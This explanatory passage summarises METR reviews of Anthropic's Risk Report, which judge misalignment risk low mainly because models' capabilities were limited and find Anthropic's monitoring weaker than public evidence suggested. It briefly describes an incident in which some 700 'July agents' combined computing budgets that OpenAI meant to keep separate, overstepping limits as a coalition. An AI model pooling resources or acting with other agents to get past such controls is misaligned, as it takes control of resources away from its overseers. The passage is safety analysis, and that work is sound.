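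Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed the argument on behalf of METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

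The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it, but did neither. The review also covered only one company's models and did not test a coalition.

The limited ability of individual agents gives less protection when they act as a group. The July agents combined computing budgets that OpenAI had meant to keep separate. A safeguard that one agent cannot defeat in a test may still fail against 700 agents.

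Single agents are also becoming more capable. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agrees that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. It also finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. If limited ability is the main protection, safeguards still in development have to be ready before that protection runs out.
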